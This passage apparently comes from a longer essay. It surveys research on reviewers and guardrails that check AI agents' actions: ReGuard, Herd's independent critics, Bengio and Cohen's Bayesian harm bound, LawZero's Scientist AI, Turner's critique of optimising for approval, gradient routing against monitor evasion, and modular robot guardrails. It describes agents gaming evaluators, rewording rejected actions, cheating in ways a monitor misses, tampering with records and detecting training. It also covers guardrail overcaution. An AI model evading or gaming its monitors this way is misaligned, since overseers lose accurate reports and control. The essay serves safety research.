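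Pandya and colleagues also trained a version of Llama Guard to predict whether the next step would cause a crash. This guard had the lowest crash rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it raised an alarm, and the car reached its goal no more often than without a guard. Adding a second model to take over the steering after an alarm hardly helped, even when that model drove well by itself, because the alarms came too late for it to recover. ReGuard learned jointly when to intervene and how to recover, but it still missed 44% of the unsafe actions because it overestimated how well it could recover from them.

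Prompted models may do better when the consequences are familiar. In a shopping test, an agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. GPT-4o and a ReGuard model trained for the task each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts. Eight carts are too few to rank the two models. Adding up prices is easier for a language model than predicting a car's path.

ReGuard's training depends on a simulator that reports harm reliably. Driving has good simulators, but most office-agent tasks, such as changing a customer's records or sending an email on someone's behalf, have nothing comparable. For those actions, a reviewer has to rely on more general knowledge of the world.

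### Fresh copies of the model as critics

In *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, Seth Herd proposes using an agent's own model to review its plans. The system would pass each plan to a fresh instance of the model, without the conversation that produced it. That instance would answer scripted questions about how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be. Other instances would estimate how likely each outcome is, in response to differently worded questions, and ordinary code would average their estimates. If an outcome was both too severe and too likely, the agent would revise the plan or ask a person.

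In the hospital example, a critic might identify a risk that the command stops the booking system. Three more instances might estimate the chance of this at 5%, 20% and 35%, an average of 20%. If the developer's limit for an outcome this serious is 1%, the agent has to ask before running the command.

The review is only partly independent. A fresh instance hasn't followed the reasoning that led the planner to a bad idea, but it reads the planner's description of the plan, which might leave out an important fact or contain instructions aimed at the reviewer. It also has the same weights as the planner, so it probably shares many of the same blind spots. Herd suggests using several different models, which would help to the extent that their errors differ.

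The proposal's main attraction is that it takes little extra effort. Developers already have a reason to check whether a plan will work, and they can use the same procedure to check whether it is safe. Herd also argues that more elaborate prompting can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. His example is Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model generates and evaluates several lines of reasoning, which raised GPT-4's success rate on a number puzzle from 4% to 74%. Unlike an answer to the puzzle, which the model can check by arithmetic, a predicted side effect can't be confirmed before it happens.

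Herd doesn't think the review is reliable enough to let an agent run unsupervised. He expects developers to weaken any review that uses too much compute or vetoes too many plans, and he notes that an agent could still misunderstand its goals. He would combine the review with safety training, explicit safety goals for the agent, and outside checks on its reasoning.

### The Bayesian harm bound

Averaging the critics' estimates can hide a serious warning from one of them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) instead bases the decision on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. The reviewer starts with a prior probability for each of many theories of how the world works. As data comes in, it updates these to posterior probabilities, giving more weight to the theories that predicted the data well. Each theory also gives a probability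 that the proposed action will cause harm.

The table applies this to the hospital command, with invented numbers.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command stops only an old test script | 0.70 | 1% | 0.007 |
| It also slows the booking system | 0.25 | 20% | 0.050 |
| It stops the booking system | 0.05 | 90% | 0.045 |

The products add up to an average risk of about 10%. The cautious rule picks the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's chance of harm, 20%. A veto threshold of 15% would therefore block the command under the cautious rule but not under the average.

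The paper proves that, with enough data,

P(harm | x, τ\*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃, D)

Here x is the situation and the proposed action, D is the data, τ\* is the true theory, and τ̃ is the theory that the cautious rule picks. In words, the true risk is no higher than the risk under the cautious theory. The proof works because the true theory generated the data, so its posterior probability eventually exceeds that of every rival. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. If the third theory in the table is true, the rule's 20% is far too low, and the reviewer can't tell that it needs more data.

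This version also assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. An agent's observations aren't, because its own actions affect what it sees next. A second version drops that assumption. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α < δ × P(τ\*), where P(τ\*) is the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

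P(harm | x, τ\*, D) ≤ the highest P(harm | x, τ, D) among the theories kept

This holds for every action at every time. Suppose the developer accepts a 10% chance that the bound fails, and the true theory has a prior of 10%. Then α must be below 0.01. All three theories in the table stay in the set, and the bound is 90%.

A realistic reviewer would need far more than three theories, and the true one could have a tiny prior. If that prior were one in a million, α would have to be below one in ten million, so the reviewer could block an action because of a theory with almost no support. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem.

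Their experiment shows the same trade-off. An agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. There were only 1,024 possible theories, so the researchers could calculate the probabilities exactly. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk.

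Even a guardrail that used the true theory failed to prevent many explosions when it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk. An episode could last 25 steps, and 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. Keeping the total risk of 25 actions below 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action. Developers of agents that take hundreds of actions would also need to set a limit for the whole task.

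The framework also covers an agent that tampers with the records. One theory might predict whether harm occurs, and another whether the system records it. Their predictions match as long as the records are accurate, so the data can't show which one is right. If α is small enough, the reviewer will probably keep both theories. The guardrail can then block the agent's first attempt at tampering, if tampering counts as a harm under the first theory.

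### Criticism of the bound

Both versions of the bound assume that the true theory is one of the candidates and has a prior above zero. They also assume that the candidates form a list, possibly infinite, that harm is a well-defined yes-or-no event, and that the reviewer can calculate the probabilities.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the first of these assumptions undermines the guarantee. If the true theory is missing, the bound gives no information about the real risk. To rule this out, a developer would have to show that the system's model of the world is accurate enough wherever harm is possible, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide.

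This seems right about the guarantee, though a guardrail without one can still be useful. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing from those considered and the data is independent, the posterior converges on the theories closest to the true one. But a theory can predict almost all the data well and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster. In a forum post that shares the paper's title, *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?* (2024), a co-author agrees that obtaining such a reviewer is probably the hard part. The post describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", not a formal proof of safety.

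### LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit led by Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a predictor that could review an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. Its immediate goal is a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, called Scientist AI.

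The predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its training data separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain human opinions and goals instead of imitating them. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it. This is meant to produce a predictor that can forecast an agent's actions but pursues no goals of its own.

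As a guardrail, the predictor compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. The system withholds an action if

ln( p / (1 − p) ) − ln( q / (1 − q) ) > threshold

where p is the probability of harm if the system acts and q is the probability if it abstains. If p is 2% and q is 1%, the difference is about 0.70. For the car heading toward an obstacle, q might be 90% and the risk of swerving 30%, which gives about −3.0, so the guardrail would allow the swerve. This handles the problem of dangerous inaction better than a fixed limit on p does. However, for small risks the rule depends almost entirely on the ratio of p to q. Doubling a one-in-a-million risk also gives about 0.69, so a threshold that blocks one of these actions would come close to blocking the other.

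The paper's main result bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. To let a serious harm through, the predictor would have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns should be rare among the networks that training could produce, and nothing in the training directly rewards them. If a disaster required 20 separate underestimates, each with an independent 10% chance, the combined probability would be 10^−20. But a neural network's errors aren't independent, and a single mistaken generalisation might cause all 20, so the bound depends heavily on the paper's assumptions about how rare dangerous predictors are and how training behaves.

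It also covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. They set out requirements for preparing the training data but don't provide a finished method for meeting them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments to test the assumptions.

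LawZero doesn't appear to have published a test of a working guardrail by late November 2026. The experimental work on its research page instead found that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activations, and could learn to tell two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers use one of these kinds during training, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to recognise when it is in training. That would be a problem for any reviewer tested only during training, because an agent could behave differently afterwards.

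### Agents that optimise for the verdict

An evaluator's mistakes become more dangerous when an agent is looking for them. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against designing agents whose goal is to find plans that an evaluator rates highly. If the evaluator can make mistakes, some bad plans will get very high ratings, and the agent has a reason to seek them out. Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about being judged hard-working by a parent. They behave alike at first, but as the second child learns how the parent judges, flattery and tricks become better ways to earn that judgment than work.

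The problem grows with the number of plans the agent considers, just as best-of-n returns more flawed answers as n grows. An intelligent agent that understood how the evaluator worked could find plans that exploit its errors much more effectively than random search. Turner therefore doubts that making the evaluator smarter along with the agent would solve the problem. Checking a plan is often easier than writing one, but perhaps not when the planner is trying to mislead the checker.

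Turner's alternative is an agent that cares about the outcome itself. If it wants to make diamonds, it has a reason to avoid errors in its own judgement of what counts as a diamond, since they would leave it with fewer diamonds. An agent that wants a high rating for diamond-making has a reason to exploit the same errors.

Critics reply that developers still have to give the agent the right goal, which also requires accurate evaluation. If developers accidentally reward a plan that produces pictures of diamonds instead of diamonds, the agent may learn to value the pictures. An evaluator also only has to be good enough that this particular agent can't find its mistakes. And people may want help with a task before they can say exactly what outcome they want. Approval might then be a better target than a fixed goal.

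The replies weaken the case for Turner's alternative more than they weaken the warning. They give no reason to expect an evaluator to withstand a much more capable agent. But Turner's argument concerns agents that make decisions to get a good verdict. It doesn't rule out using an evaluator in training, or giving it a veto over an agent with some other aim.

### With and without training against the reviewer

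Herd notes that if developers don't train the agent any further with reinforcement learning, nothing directly pushes it to deceive its reviewer. The reviewer still makes mistakes, but the agent's actions have not adapted to them. However, most current agents have already had a lot of reinforcement learning, and some may have learned to side with whatever grades them, even if this reviewer was not used in their training.

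At run time, an agent can reword a rejected action and submit it again, much as attackers do with a filter, so some pressure on the reviewer can return. A system can limit this by counting rejections across the whole task and bringing in a person after the second or third.

Training the agent against the reviewer creates much more pressure, and a developer can do this unintentionally. If the reviewer's vetoes stop the agent from finishing tasks during training, harmful actions that get past the reviewer will earn more reward than those it blocks, even if the reward formula leaves out the reviewer's verdict.

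In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks that rewarded certain kinds of cheating, using a monitor that could detect only some of them. When the monitor's alarms lowered the reward, the models stopped cheating in the ways it could detect and cheated in other ways. In the test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the detectable kind disappeared but the model used another kind in about 26% of its attempts, so a developer who trusted the monitor would have wrongly concluded that the cheating had stopped.

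Their remedy uses the monitor to control which neurons learn from each attempt, without changing the reward. They add two groups of new neurons to the network. Attempts that the monitor flags change only one group, while all other attempts change both. After training, the researchers delete the group that learned from the flagged attempts. Because being flagged never lowers the model's reward, the model gains nothing by evading the monitor. In the 8-billion-parameter test, deleting the neurons reduced cheating of every kind to almost zero. The model's success rate on a version of the task without opportunities to cheat was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

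The method can also remove useful skills, and it fails if the undetected cheating has too little in common with the detected kind. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which penalties backfire, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice. Their monitors in the reinforcement learning tests were simple programs with known blind spots, and a language model reviewer might give different results.

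#### One scorer as reward and check

These results are also a reason not to use the same scorer both as a training reward and as a check on the finished agent. Suppose 10% of an agent's actions are harmful and the scorer detects 90% of those. If training removes every harmful action the scorer detects and changes nothing else, about 1% of the remaining actions are harmful. The same scorer would approve all of these, so using it as a check would add nothing, while a different scorer that caught half of them would halve the remaining harm. If the agent has also learned new ways around the original scorer, as in Ward and colleagues' experiment, that scorer would miss those as well.

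The reused scorer may still catch something when the agent meets situations that its training didn't cover. A developer who has only one good scorer might therefore keep it as a check, but shouldn't treat a low veto rate as evidence of safety, because the agent was trained to choose actions that this scorer approves. A developer with two scorers would often do better to train with the weaker one, if it is good enough for that, and save the stronger one for deployment. The developer would also have to avoid using the reserved scorer to choose among trained versions of the agent, since repeated selection is a slower way of optimising against it.

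### Separate guardrails for robots

Robotics researchers also disagree about whether safety belongs inside the model or in a separate component. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue for a separate component in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. Others think developers should train the robot's model to behave safely, using methods such as RLHF or a written constitution. Kim, Chen and colleagues accept that this training improves ordinary behaviour, but they object that if the model fails in an unfamiliar situation, nothing checks its decision before it reaches the motors.

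They also think no single guardrail is enough. A filter that prevents collisions can't detect when handing someone a knife may be dangerous, and a language model that can detect this may be too slow to prevent a collision. Their design therefore has two gates. A decision gate checks the plan and can trigger a new plan or a question to the user, and an action gate checks each movement and can change it before it reaches the motors.

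One example is a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children might make the robot freeze while holding the pan. The proposed design treats the child as an area to avoid and increases the required distance from 0.3 metres to 1 metre because the pan is hot. The decision gate lets the robot continue if the action gate can keep that distance, so the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

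The paper offers arguments and examples but no experiments, so it can't establish the "necessary" in its title. Pandya and colleagues' results support part of its case. One ReGuard model protected three driving models of different sizes without access to their weights, so a guardrail can be separate from the agent. But ReGuard worked better than a separately trained monitor and recovery model, which is evidence against splitting the guardrail itself into individually replaceable parts.

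It is also hard to make a guardrail independent of the model it checks. Kim, Chen and colleagues say the two shouldn't share parameters or training objectives, but they acknowledge that large models from different companies may have learned from much of the same data. They also want the robot's model to learn not to propose actions that the gates would reject. This would reduce unnecessary stops, but it trains the model against its reviewer, so the model could learn which unsafe actions the gates allow.
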